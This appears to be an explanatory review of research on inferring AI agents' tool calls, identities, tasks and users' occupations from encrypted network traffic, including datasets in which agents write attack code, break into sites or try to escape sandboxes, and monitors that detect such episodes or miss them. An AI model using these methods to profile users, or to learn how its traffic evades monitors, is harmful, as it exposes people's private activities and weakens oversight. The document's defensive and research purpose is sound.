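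When the agent had made a single call, the gap exceeded five minutes after 0.7% of commands, about 7% of calls to sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts), and about 7% of questions to the user. A gap that long is thus about ten times as likely after a sub-agent call or a question as after a command, so an attacker who sees one might reasonably guess that the agent had called a sub-agent or asked a question.

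That guess would usually be wrong. Commands made up 52.2% of all tool calls on the platform, sub-agents 1.7% and questions to the user 0.4%. In 100,000 calls, this works out as follows:

| Tool | Calls | Share over five minutes | Gaps over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 52,200 | 0.7% | 365 |
| Sub-agent | 1,700 | 7% | 119 |
| Question to the user | 400 | 7% | 28 |

Commands would cause 365 of these 512 long gaps, or 71%. This is a rough estimate, because the usage shares cover all calls, while the gap lengths cover only calls made one at a time. Inferring the tool from a long gap has the same base-rate problem as judging a single response from a voice agent. Codex uses its tools just as unevenly. Its exec_command tool accounted for 73% of the timed calls, so an attacker who always guessed it would be right that often without timing anything.

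A long pause may also be the user reading or typing. In the logs behind *TraceLab*, about 17,000 tool calls lasted more than a minute, and about 17,000 pauses by the developers lasted more than 1.4 minutes. When an on-path observer sees a pause longer than 1.4 minutes, it is therefore at least as likely to come from the user as from a tool call.

A very short pause is better evidence of a tool call than a longer one, because few people can read an answer and reply within half a second. Someone who can time only the whole response would miss a tool call of 0.3 seconds but could notice one of several minutes, because the model's generation time also varies. In the same logs, stretches of generation had a median of 5.7 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than 22.2 seconds.

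### Three calls in one turn

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model's first response requests two tool calls at once, one to read a file and one to run the tests. Its second response requests an edit, and its third explains the fix. The tools run on the developer's machine, and each response takes 6 seconds, a figure invented for this example.

| Event | Clock |
|---|---|
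| The first response ends, requesting a file read and a test run | 6.0 s |
| The file read finishes | 6.1 s |
| The test run finishes and the agent sends both results | 54.0 s |
| The second response ends, requesting an edit | 60.0 s |
| The edit finishes and the agent sends the result | 60.3 s |
| The final answer ends | 66.3 s |

If an on-path observer sees a pause of 48 seconds and another of 0.3 seconds, the shorter one is almost certainly a tool call, because no person would reply so quickly. The longer one could be a tool call or a user's reply, since the median gap after an agent asked the user a question was 47 seconds in Zheng and colleagues' data.

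The observer can't identify the tools from these pauses. A build, an installation, a slow search or a sub-agent could also take 48 seconds, and reading a file or running a quick command could take 0.3 seconds. ANT classifies such steps from the packets themselves.

Someone counting the pauses would also miss the file read, because it ran in parallel with the slower tests. The file read could have taken 47 seconds instead of 0.1 without changing either pause. In the developers' logs, the agents averaged 10.8 tool calls per user request but returned results to the model only 7.8 times, so even a correct count of the pauses would leave out more than a quarter of the calls.

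The observer can better infer when the calls happened. Both calls in the first pair started after the first response ended at 6.0 seconds and finished by 54.0 seconds, give or take the network delay. The file read finished almost immediately after the first response ended, but the observer can only place it somewhere in that 48-second window. The observer can place the edit within a window of 0.3 seconds.

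An observer who could time only the whole turn would know that it took 66.3 seconds, but not whether the agent spent that time on tools or on hidden reasoning.

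## AgentPrint: recognising tool use in encrypted ChatGPT traffic

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that their classifier, AgentPrint, could recognise from encrypted ChatGPT traffic what kind of tool an agent had used, which agent it was and, over repeated use, roughly what the user did for a living. AgentPrint exploits differences in the packets around a pause. A generated image, for instance, arrives as one large download, while a summary of search results arrives as a long stream of text. The length of the pause alone is less informative, since an observer can't tell from a 48-second pause whether a coding agent was running tests or searching the web.

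AgentPrint's scores come from using the number, size and timing of packets together. Zhang and colleagues report no result for timing alone, which would probably do worse.

### Fifty custom GPTs

The agents were GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can customise with instructions, reference files and tools. A GPT can browse the web, generate images, run code, analyse documents or call another company's API. OpenAI's servers make all the tool calls, so every tool is server-executed from the user's point of view.

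When a GPT searches the web, the requests leave from OpenAI's data centre, so an observer near the user sees only the connection to ChatGPT. This makes the observer's task harder than it would be with an agent on the user's own machine. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues studied such local agents, which visit 70 to 140 domains for each request, in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. An observer can see the addresses and times of these visits and infer the user's prompt from them.

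Zhang and colleagues model the attacker as an on-path observer. They assume that the observer can tell when a conversation starts, for example from ChatGPT's known IP addresses, and that the user talks to one agent at a time.

The researchers took 50 of the most popular GPTs from a public ranking, leaving out near-duplicates and any GPT that used no tools, such as a language teacher that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. Even a GPT with tools doesn't use them for every question. An email-writing agent, for example, may answer a health question in text. So the researchers asked each agent to describe its functions and suggest requests that would trigger them, then refined the suggestions by hand. An agent called Diagram listed six types of diagram it could draw, and they had it write requests for each type. The final set had 150 prompts per agent.

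The researchers also tried to keep the task from becoming too easy by varying the length of the prompts, giving agents with similar functions identical prompts, and preferring requests that an agent could complete in a single exchange.

A script on three rented servers in Singapore opened a browser, picked a GPT, entered a prompt and recorded the packets. If the response contained links, the script followed one of them half the time, as a user might. After discarding text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters, the researchers had 7,311 traces from the 50 agents, about 146 per agent, each with a distinct prompt. They collected 428 more traces from 166 other GPTs to represent agents that the attacker had never studied.

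### Six recordings

Zhang and colleagues present six traces as typical examples:

| Task | Traffic over time |
|---|---|
| Searching the web for papers | One burst during retrieval and another during the summary |
| Drawing a diagram through a slow API | Text describing the layout, one API call, a long silence, then several requests from the browser |
| Searching the literature through a fast API | A quick API call, a long stretch of text, then several requests from the browser |
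| Writing Python code and running it remotely | A long exchange with many steps |
| Generating an image | A text description, a wait, then a large burst of data |
| Answering in text only | A fairly even flow |

The diagram and the literature search both involved a call to an outside API, but only the diagram caused a long silence. Someone who timed the two conversations would probably notice the diagram call and might miss the search. The silence also depended on how fast the diagram service was that day, so if its operator bought faster servers, an attacker would have to record new examples.

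The diagram and the image, by contrast, have similar timing, since both responses start with text and then pause. They differ in the amount of data that follows. In both cases, the timing would reveal that the agent had probably called a tool, and the size of the download would reveal which kind.

According to Zhang and colleagues, "Timing and volume alone are sufficient to differentiate behaviors", so an observer doesn't need to decrypt anything. The volume of data helps a good deal in distinguishing the behaviors in these examples, so the claim is not about timing alone.

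### From packets to a matrix

AgentPrint's neural network requires an input of fixed size, but a conversation may produce from a few hundred to many thousands of packets. AgentPrint therefore divides each trace into 1,800 time windows and adds up the traffic in each.

Every packet *i* in a trace has an arrival time *t<sub>i</sub>*, a direction *d<sub>i</sub>* (from the user or to the user) and a size *s<sub>i</sub>* in bytes. Let $P_{d,j}$ be the set of packets whose direction is *d* and whose arrival time falls in window *j*. For each of these sets, AgentPrint computes the number of packets

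$$N_{d,j} = |P_{d,j}|$$

and the number of bytes

$$B_{d,j} = \sum_{i \in P_{d,j}} s_i$$

The second formula adds up the sizes of the packets that the first one counts. Two directions, two measures and 1,800 windows make 7,200 numbers per conversation.

A small invented example shows what this keeps. Suppose a conversation lasts eight seconds and consists of seven packets:

| Time | Direction | Size |
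|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | From the user | 600 bytes |
| 0.9 s | To the user | 200 bytes |
| 1.4 s | To the user | 200 bytes |
| 6.3 s | To the user | 1,400 bytes |
| 6.4 s | To the user | 1,400 bytes |
| 6.5 s | From the user | 100 bytes |
| 7.1 s | To the user | 300 bytes |

With four windows of two seconds each, the matrix is:

| | 0–2 s | 2–4 s | 4–6 s | 6–8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets from the user | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
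| Packets to the user | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bytes from the user | 600 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bytes to the user | 400 | 0 | 0 | 3,100 |

The connection was silent for 4.9 seconds, from 1.4 to 6.3, which appears in the matrix as two empty columns. These columns show only that the silence lasted between four and eight seconds, but narrower windows give a better estimate. If a one-minute conversation has 1,800 windows, each covers about 33 milliseconds.

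If the agent had returned a 1.4-megabyte image instead of text, the two empty columns would look the same, but the last column would contain about a thousand packets. Packet counts therefore don't measure timing alone, since a larger file takes more packets. To find out what timing contributes, someone would have to record only whether each column contains traffic and retrain the classifier.

It is also unclear whether the classifier's input preserves the length of a pause in seconds. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe dividing each trace into 1,800 windows of equal duration. A ten-second pause would then fill 600 windows of a 30-second conversation but only 200 of a 90-second one, so the input would show what share of the conversation was silent but not for how long. The main text refers instead to windows of fixed length, which would preserve the seconds. An attacker would need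 these fixed windows to tell a slow tool from a fast one.

The classifier is a convolutional neural network, adapted from one that other researchers had used to recognise websites. It slides small filters along the matrix, and each filter produces a high value where a certain local pattern occurs, such as a burst after a stretch of zeros. Later layers combine these values into longer patterns. Near its final layer, the network computes a score for each class at successive points in the conversation. It then averages these scores over time and converts the averages into probabilities, so it assigns a single label to the whole conversation.

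The researchers trained it on 80% of the traces, used 10% for validation and tested it on the remaining 10%. They did this for ten random splits and averaged the results.

### Five kinds of behaviour

For the first test, Zhang and colleagues sorted conversations into five classes:

- Action, in which the agent called an outside API
- Analysis, which covers work on documents and data and apparently also running code
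- Image, in which the agent generated a picture
- Redirect, in which the response sent the user to another website
- Plain Text, in which the agent used no tool

The researchers measured success by the macro F1 score. For a single class, precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The macro F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

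The study reports a macro F1 of 0.924 in the main text but 88.9% in the appendix. Both figures seem to describe the same experiment, and no later version appears to reconcile them. The classifier is far better than chance by either figure, but the lower one implies almost 50% more error.

The errors listed in the appendix mostly don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the agent called a tool. The classifier labelled 10 Plain Text conversations as Redirect and 7 Redirect conversations as Plain Text, but neither class involves a tool. It also labelled 11 Redirect conversations as Action, which would be false alarms. Some of these labels may be partly right, because Action and Redirect often occur in the same conversation, and the study doesn't explain which label such a conversation received.

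Zhang and colleagues excluded web browsing from the five classes because it so often accompanied other behaviour. It is probably the tool that ordinary ChatGPT users trigger most, and the study includes an example trace for it but no score.

The conversations also contained much less plain text than everyday use would, because the researchers chose agents for their tools, wrote prompts to trigger those tools, and removed short text-only answers. In everyday use, false alarms would therefore make up a larger share of all alarms, as with the voice agents.

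AgentPrint wasn't designed to count or locate tool calls. A conversation with one API call and one with five would both belong to the Action class. The empty columns show when each pause in traffic began and ended, so an attacker could guess that a call happened then. But the researchers had no record from OpenAI of when each tool ran, and the pause could equally have come from a queue or hidden reasoning.

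### Naming the agent

The second test was to pick out the particular GPT. The researchers varied two conditions. In the closed set, every conversation came from one of the 50 agents, while the open set also included the 166 unfamiliar ones. The classifier saw either just the traffic between the browser and ChatGPT or everything the browser sent and received during the conversation. These are the macro F1 scores:

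| | ChatGPT traffic only | All browser traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| Open set | 0.812 | 0.848 |

Random guessing among 50 agents would be right 2% of the time. The extra traffic added about 0.04, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the other websites that some agents send their users to. An observer further along the path, who sees only the ChatGPT connection, would not get this gain.

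An observer who can identify the agent may not need to recognise the tool. The store page for the agent Diagram explains what it does, so a long pause in a conversation with it probably means that it is generating a diagram. This inference works only for specialised agents, because a general assistant with ten tools could be using any of them.

The agents that AgentPrint recognised best had an unusual outside API or a distinctive ability such as running code, while those that mostly produced text were easier to confuse. This suggests that tool calls helped, but answer length may have helped too. Writing and programming agents generally gave much longer answers than art and lifestyle agents, and this difference would show in the traffic even if none of them had used a tool.

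A high score for recognising agents doesn't prove that a classifier recognised their tool calls, because plain answers can also be told apart by their traffic. In a later experiment, reported in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times each, in direct exchanges between a user and a model. Using only the size, direction and timing of packets, their classifier identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as summarising or writing code, with a mean accuracy of 76.7%.

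The open-set test was also much easier for the attacker than the real GPT store would be. Only about 6% of the test traces came from unfamiliar agents, and each such trace is a chance to name the wrong agent. By October 2024, users had created 755,297 GPTs with more than 172 million conversations in total. The 50 agents in the study had about 48 million two months earlier, so roughly 70% of conversations with GPTs involved an agent outside the attacker's list.

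### From agents to occupations

If an attacker can recognise agents over weeks or months, the user's habits may reveal their job. A programmer will use coding agents, and a doctor may use one that searches the medical literature. Zhang and colleagues scored how well a user's agents matched each group of jobs, using O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 923 occupations down into work activities. A language model judged which activities each agent could help with. An agent counted as evidence for a group, such as medical jobs, if its activities overlapped with that group's, and agents the user relied on more got more weight.

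The AgentPrint study tested this on two sets of users without recording traffic from either. The first set was simulated. One language model generated a working day for each occupation, and another chose the five agents that would help most. For the 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models can assist with many tasks, the attack's first three guesses included the correct group 73.9% of the time. Across all 923 occupations, this fell to 58.9%.

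The second set consisted of 49 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They looked at descriptions of 55 agents, selected those they would probably use at work and ranked their top five. The researchers then added random errors to the rankings to imitate an attacker who identifies agents as accurately as AgentPrint did. The correct group was among the first three guesses 69.1% of the time. This figure therefore combines what people said they would use with AgentPrint's accuracy on other traffic.

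It also needs a baseline. There were only 11 groups in the results, and they differed greatly in size. Of the 49 participants, 13 were managers, 12 were technologists and 8 worked in clerical or service jobs. An attacker who always named those three groups would have been right for 33 of the 49, or 67.3%, without observing anything. The same calculation for one and two guesses gives:

| | Simulated users | Survey participants |
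|---|---|---|
| First guess, attack | 41.2% | 46.3% |
| First guess, largest group | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| Two guesses, attack | 63.4% | 60.1% |
| Two guesses, two largest groups | 39.2% | 51.0% |
| Three guesses, attack | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Three guesses, three largest groups | 51.7% | 67.3% |

The comparison puts the attack at a slight disadvantage, because the attack had no access to the group sizes. A person's choice of agents clearly carries information about their job, as the first guesses show. But with 49 participants, a score near 69% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the headline result for real people is statistically indistinguishable from the score for naming the three largest groups.

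Accuracy also varied widely around the average. The first guess was right about 90% of the time for the six medical workers and never for the two operators. The medical workers were presumably so easy to classify because they used specialised agents.

Most agents reveal little about more sensitive matters, such as health or politics. Zhang and colleagues had a language model assess 12,432 widely used GPTs. It judged that using 3,184 of them would point to a specific occupation, but only 110 would point to a specific health condition and 25 to a political position. For the few people who use one of the health or political agents, a single conversation could be enough to reveal their condition or position.

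### Beyond the recorded traffic

All of AgentPrint's traffic came from the same script on the same three servers, and random splits put very similar conversations into the training and test sets. A real attacker would train on their own recordings and then monitor traffic from strangers with different browsers, connections and habits.

Research on recognising websites from encrypted traffic gives some reason for doubt. Pouryousef and colleagues note that laboratory performance in that field may not carry over to realistic conditions. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, every model trained only on scripted browsing scored below 10% on traffic from people. Training on browsing by language-model agents raised the scores to around 80%.

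This problem may be smaller for a conversation with a GPT than for a visit to a website, because the user mostly types a prompt and waits. Zhang and colleagues also tried to vary the prompts. But their script always used an agent for its intended purpose, whereas people ask follow-up questions, change their minds and leave halfway through an answer.

One other group has tested AgentPrint, on a rather different task. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) adapted it to compare it with their own attack on agents that browse the web. They used it to infer broad categories of private information, and its first guess was right 43% of the time on questions from the website Stack Exchange and 16% of the time in longer conversations. Liang and colleagues warn that adapting an attack to a new setting may weaken it, so these figures don't refute the original ones, but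 they suggest that the method needs substantial retuning for each new kind of agent.

Providers already pad and batch streamed text to hide the lengths of individual words, but this does not hide a pause of several seconds or a large image. Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger measures, including dummy packets and reshaping the traffic. They promise an initial analysis of these measures in the supplementary material, but the appendices do not contain one. The study therefore provides no evidence on how well AgentPrint would work against a provider that tried to stop it.

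### What a list of tools is worth

Even an attack that revealed every tool an agent called, in order, would not show what the agent sent to those tools or what they returned. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called PrivacyTrace to measure how much of the private information lies in the sequence of calls, the inputs and the results.

The researchers created 1,000 fictional people, each with 17 attributes such as age, religion, occupation and health. For each person, a language model wrote one task in each of four areas: travel, health, shopping and career learning. Another model then played the person while an agent carried out the task with real tools. The 4,000 conversations contained 67,950 tool calls, or about 17 each. A language model acting as the attacker read the record of the tool calls from one conversation and had to guess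 all 17 of the person's attributes.

| What the attacker saw | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes to guess | 17.97% |
| Tool names, descriptions and order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus the results | 24.54% |
| The same, plus the arguments | 27.71% |
| The full record | 26.25% |

The arguments an agent sends to a tool, such as a search query or the addresses for a route, revealed more about the user than the results did, probably because results also include options unrelated to the user. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, the places, travel times and modes of transport in a series of map requests hint at where someone lives, their health and their religion. An observer who knew only that the agent had used a map would not learn these things.

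The overall percentages are low partly because four of the attributes were a name, an email address, a phone number and a government identifier. The attacker recovered only 35 of these 16,000 items. For the other 13 attributes, the attacker recovered about 34% using the full record, compared with at most 23.5% by guessing.

The second row of the table corresponds to a timing attack, but its attacker knew the exact name of every tool, whereas AgentPrint only assigns one of five labels to a whole conversation. Even with this extra information, the attacker did worse than with no record at all. The tool names can't have made the answer harder to find, since an ideal attacker could have ignored them and scored 17.97%. The language model presumably gave them too much weight, and a more careful attacker might extract something useful. The records also contained no timestamps, so PrivacyTrace doesn't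 measure what the timing of the calls might add.

The people and their tasks were synthetic, and real users may have more distinctive habits. Observing someone for longer also makes the attacker's guesses more accurate. When the attacker could link the full records of all four conversations, it guessed 32.77% of the attributes correctly. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that occupations became easier to guess when an attacker knew more of the agents a person used.

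Identifying a GPT can reveal more about its user than identifying one of the tools in PrivacyTrace, which gave its agent general-purpose tools that almost anyone might use, such as maps, web search and weather. Many GPTs serve a single purpose, and using one built for a particular disease would suggest something about a person's health even if the observer didn't know the arguments of any tool call. But a hospital's general assistant could look up the same disease through an ordinary database query, and an observer who recognised only the type of call would learn very little about the patient.

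## ANT: identifying the steps of an agent from its network traffic

AgentPrint assigns one label to a whole conversation, so it can't identify the individual steps of a task. In October 2026, Li and colleagues released ANT (Agent Network Traffic), a dataset of traffic recordings divided into steps, such as searching the web or installing software. The agents ran on the client, so the recordings contain both the requests to the model and the tools' connections. The researchers tested 13 existing classifiers on up to three questions: which step an agent was on, what kind of job it was doing and whether the job was malicious.

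None of these tests used timing alone. But two of the classifiers were trained the same way and differ in whether they receive timestamps, so comparing them gives a narrow test of what timing added.

### The recordings

ANT contains 3,114 episodes, each a complete run of an agent on one problem. The agents were Claude Code (with three different models behind it), Codex and Qwen Code. Their 20 tasks fall into five scenarios:

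| Scenario | Examples | Episodes | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data work | Fixing bugs, analysing data | 516 | 8,689 |
| General questions | Finding facts on the web | 1,014 | 9,359 |
| Scientific evidence | Checking a claim against papers | 853 | 5,044 |
| Operating applications | Booking a train, posting on a forum | 315 | 7,587 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Writing attack code, breaking into a website | 416 | 9,370 |

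Each run had its own virtual network, which kept its packets separate from those of other runs. An observer of a real laptop would first have to separate the agent's traffic from other traffic, such as email and software updates. For safety, the agents attacked only isolated containers, and ordinary tasks that changed data, such as bookings, used simulated services on the same server. A simulated booking service may reply much faster than a real one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their timing may differ from real deployments.

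### From log entries to packets

During each run, the researchers recorded the packets and kept the agent's session log, which gives the time of each model call and tool call. They sorted the packets by arrival time and split the recording at the start of each logged step. If the log had a search starting at 4.0 seconds and a page fetch at 9.5, a packet at 9.4 seconds would belong to the search and one at 9.6 to the fetch, even if both travelled over the same connection.

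A language model read the log and named each step, which produced 3,295 different labels. A clustering algorithm merged these into 47 groups of similar meaning. The groups are rather arbitrary. When the researchers repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the results had an agreement score of about 0.51, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance. Some of the classifiers' errors may therefore be confusions between groups that another run would have merged.

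A step typically covers the model's planning, the tool call and the reading of the result, so it is broader than the call itself. Some steps appear to involve no call at all, such as those in the groups for task prompts and conversation input, which make up 305 of the 2,102 labelled steps in the test set.

### Searches and page fetches

Claude Code's web search runs on the model provider's servers, while its page fetch runs on the user's machine. During a search, nearly all the traffic is therefore between the user's machine and the provider. A fetch adds a Domain Name System (DNS) lookup, which finds the site's address, and a download from the site.

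An observer who watched only the connection to the provider would see a pause in both cases, and could tell the cases apart only by which side ended the pause. An observer who could see all the machine's traffic would also notice the DNS lookup and the connection to another site.

The classifiers probably had less information than a real observer would. Li and colleagues hid the IP addresses so that the classifiers couldn't memorise them. They also left out steps without usable TCP packets, which suggests that the classifiers received only TCP traffic. DNS lookups usually travel over a different protocol, UDP, so one of the clearest signs of a page fetch may have been missing. In the reported errors, 37 of 204 page fetches (18%) were labelled as searches, and 35 of 527 searches (7%) were labelled as page fetches. A real observer could probably distinguish the two more accurately.

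### Steps and scenarios

Eight of the classifiers, all originally designed to recognise websites, were tested on 2,101 individual steps and labelled between 35.5% and 46.2% of them correctly. Random guessing among 47 groups would be right about 2% of the time, but always answering "search" would score 25%, because a quarter of the steps were searches.

The classifiers did much better on common steps than on rare ones. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the steps but at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers. For the best classifier, this implies roughly 60% accuracy on those ten groups and at most 15% on the other 37. An observer could often recognise a search or a page fetch, but would usually miss rarer steps, such as an attempt to guess a password.

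These scores also depend on information that a real observer wouldn't have. The logs supplied the boundaries between steps, so the classifiers never had to find them in the recording. ANT is therefore evidence about which step an agent took, but not about when a tool call happened or how many calls there were. An observer who misplaced a boundary would mix the packets of two steps, which would presumably lower the accuracy.

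An attacker may not need to know when each step starts and ends. In *A Web Traffic Analysis Attack Using Only Timing Information*, Feghhi and Leith (2014) recognised web pages from the timing of the user's outgoing packets, without knowing when each page load started or ended, and their mean success rates exceeded 90%. But a web page tends to produce similar requests on each visit, whereas two searches by an agent may have little in common, so the agent's steps are probably harder to find.

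The scenario test used whole episodes, so it avoided the problem of boundaries. The 13 classifiers identified the right scenario in 43.1% to 72.7% of 209 test episodes, compared with 34% for always guessing general questions. They often confused general questions with scientific evidence, since both consist largely of searching, reading and writing an answer. Connections lasted 59.5% longer on average in the scientific episodes, but the classifiers didn't reliably use this difference.

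When Li and colleagues removed everything except the model calls and retrained eight classifiers, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. When they instead removed the model calls and kept the rest, it fell by 4.3 points. AgentPrint had performed slightly better with the browser's other traffic included, so the two studies disagree on whether traffic other than model calls helps.

One possible reason is that most of these classifiers read only the beginning of an episode, often the first 5,000 packets. The average episode contained 33 megabytes, which would fill more than 20,000 packets of the usual maximum size. A large download early in the run could fill a classifier's entire input before the agent had done much of its work. If so, an observer who sees only the connection to the provider loses little accuracy and may even gain some.

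Deleting a single step reduced scenario accuracy by an average of 7.0 points when the step was typical of the task and 3.8 points when it was not.

### Detecting malicious episodes

All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate at telling malicious episodes from benign ones, yet seven of them missed more than half of the malicious episodes. This is possible because the test set had 189 benign episodes and only 20 malicious ones. A program that called every episode benign would be right 189 times out of 209, or 90.4% of the time, without detecting anything. Converting some of the published rates back into episodes gives:

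| Method | Malicious episodes caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "benign" | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| TFusion | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

AWF, an early neural network for recognising websites, caught three attacks and raised three false alarms, so it was exactly as accurate as a program that never raises an alarm.

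Four classifiers caught nearly every attempt to break into a website but none of the episodes in which the agent wrote attack code or tried to escape a sandbox. Breaking into a website changes the traffic because the agent scans the site and sends it many unusual requests. Writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code, because the difference is in the text, which is encrypted.

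Deep Fingerprinting achieved its impressive results on a favourable test. The researchers split episodes at random within each task, so the classifier was trained on other runs of all three malicious tasks. The 3,114 episodes also came from only 659 distinct problems, and runs of the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets. A new kind of attack might be much harder to recognise.

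Misuse would also be rarer in practice than in the test. If one episode in 1,000 were malicious, Deep Fingerprinting would catch 85 of the 100 malicious episodes among 100,000 and raise about 1,060 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. FlowLens and TFusion raised no false alarms in the test, but it included only 189 benign episodes, so their actual false alarm rates could still be as high as about 1.6%.

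### What timestamps added

Deep Fingerprinting receives only the direction of each packet, written as 1 for outgoing and −1 for incoming. Tik-Tok uses the same kind of neural network but multiplies each direction by the packet's timestamp. Suppose the user's machine sends a packet at 0.2 seconds and receives one at 0.9 seconds and another at 6.3. Deep Fingerprinting gets the sequence 1, −1, −1, while Tik-Tok gets 0.2, −0.9, −6.3, which also shows the 5.4-second pause between the two incoming packets.

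Li and colleagues trained both classifiers with the same settings and gave both up to 5,000 packets, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. Tik-Tok correctly classified 205 of the 209 episodes (98.1%) as malicious or benign, and Deep Fingerprinting correctly classified 204 (97.6%). Retraining the networks from another random start could easily erase this one-episode difference. A third classifier, Var-CNN, also received timing and made 12 errors, but its network has a different design, so its lower score doesn't show that timing reduced accuracy.

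The comparison measures what timing adds for an observer who already knows the direction of every packet. It doesn't measure what the observer could learn from timing alone, which could be a great deal if the two signals overlap. Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues (2019), in *Tik-Tok*, the study that introduced the method, tested both on visits to websites through the anonymity network Tor:

| Traffic | Direction only | Timing only | Both |
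|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary websites | 98.4% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| The same websites with dummy packets added | 91.0% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| Onion sites (reachable only through Tor) | 53% | 66% | 64.7% |

For ordinary websites, timing alone worked almost as well as direction alone, but adding timing to direction did not change the results. Tik-Tok's gain of one episode on ANT therefore doesn't show whether timing alone reveals almost everything or very little. Finding out would require training the same network on ANT's timestamps without the directions.

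Even that wouldn't isolate the length of a pause, because a list of arrival times also shows how many packets arrived. Timing also depends on the connection. When Rahman and colleagues trained on most of their Tor connections and tested on the slowest tenth, accuracy on ordinary websites was 82.3% with timing alone and 92.9% with packet direction alone.

Timing can also help a website recognise which agent is visiting. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the intervals between requests from six web agents. Claude's requests were fast and consistent across trials, Gemini's were slow but evenly spaced, and ChatGPT's intervals varied the most. These patterns reflect an agent's overall pace but don't show which tools it used between requests.

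### Teams of agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents, which produces more traffic and more pauses. In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell what such a team was working on. Teams of two to five agents worked on 15 tasks in each of ten categories, including bargaining, coding, medical questions and contract analysis. The researchers ran each task up to 15 times with every agent able to talk to every other agent, and up to 15 times with a central planner coordinating them.

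The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and the language model, but not the messages between agents. The number of recordings is unclear because the abstract gives 2,838 runs and the methods section gives 3,970.

With all 247 traffic features, the classifier named the right category 85.3% of the time when the agents talked freely and 86.0% with a central planner, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures average the accuracy for each category, so a common category can't inflate them as one did in ANT's test for malicious episodes. The researchers also kept all runs of a task together when they divided the data, so the classifier had to recognise the categories of tasks it had never seen.

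Removing every feature based on packet sizes or amounts of data lowered accuracy to 54.0% and 58.7%. The remaining features included the direction and grouping of packets as well as idle periods and the times between packets, so timing alone would probably have done somewhat worse. Long idle periods may partly come from tools, since the amount of tool activity between model calls differed by task. But the classifier predicted the team's task, and a correct prediction wouldn't show which tools the agents had called.

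An observer who saw the traffic of only one agent in the team still reached 66.5% accuracy when the agents talked freely and 78.0% when they had a central planner. Changing how the agents were organised reduced accuracy more. A classifier trained on one arrangement and tested on the other was right 52% of the time, compared with 83% when the arrangement stayed the same.

All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the recorded traffic never left that machine. The internet would add delays that vary from packet to packet, which would make the timing features less reliable.

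Pouryousef and colleagues did test timing alone on ordinary conversations between one user and a model, where no tools were involved:

| Task | Guessing | Timing only | All features | All except timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying one of ten models | 10% | 66.5% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Identifying one of six kinds of prompt, from the response | 16.7% | 55.4% | 67.4% | 60.1% |

Timing alone identified the model two thirds of the time, yet removing it from the full feature set made no difference because the other features already contained the same information, much as packet directions did for ordinary websites. Timing mattered more for recognising the kind of prompt, where removing it lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Neither result applies directly to tool calls, but both show why a small gain from adding timestamps is poor evidence that timestamps reveal little.

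### Monitoring agents at work

Li and colleagues present ANT as a tool for administrators who want to audit the agents on their organisation's network without reading anyone's messages. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of agents that employees run without approval, describes several risks that make such audits necessary. An agent may send company data to a provider that has no contract with the company, or run commands on a machine that holds passwords and source code. If something goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell which agent caused it. Most of these employees mean no harm and may not know that a policy exists.

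Canale and Soulis doubt that behaviour alone can reveal an agent. An agent might be a script that keeps a connection open to a language model and runs commands on the user's machine. The same script connected to some other web service would behave identically but would not be an agent. They call this second program the agent's behavioural twin. They tested two simple rules that flagged programs for keeping a connection open and running commands, and both rules flagged every twin. Their own detector, which runs on the employee's machine and checks which service a program connects to, flagged none of them. The test was small, with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs on one computer.

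The rules Canale and Soulis tested ignored timing, but they acknowledge that a better detector might use the way a model streams its text, or the delay between the end of a response and the agent's next command. That delay ends when the tool starts, so it excludes the tool's running time. Commands that repeatedly follow a response within milliseconds are unlikely to come from a person, but they could come from an ordinary script waiting for some other service.

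They also object to traffic analysis on privacy grounds. Attacks on encrypted traffic can infer the topic of a conversation, which they say comes "uncomfortably close to the content that a governance tool should not look at". An administrator who uses ANT's classifiers to look for malicious code would also learn which employees were researching medical papers or booking travel. Li and colleagues accept that attackers could use the same methods to infer private activities, but argue that building defences requires studying these methods.

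Canale and Soulis say that even their own detector raises this concern, because its hourly reports add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. The detector shows the user a notice instead of blocking the agent, partly because blocking tends to push people towards tools that the company can't see. EU data protection law requires employers to collect no more data than they need and to tell employees about the collection. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before they introduce a way of monitoring staff. Similar duties would presumably apply to an employer that analysed the timing of its employees' traffic.

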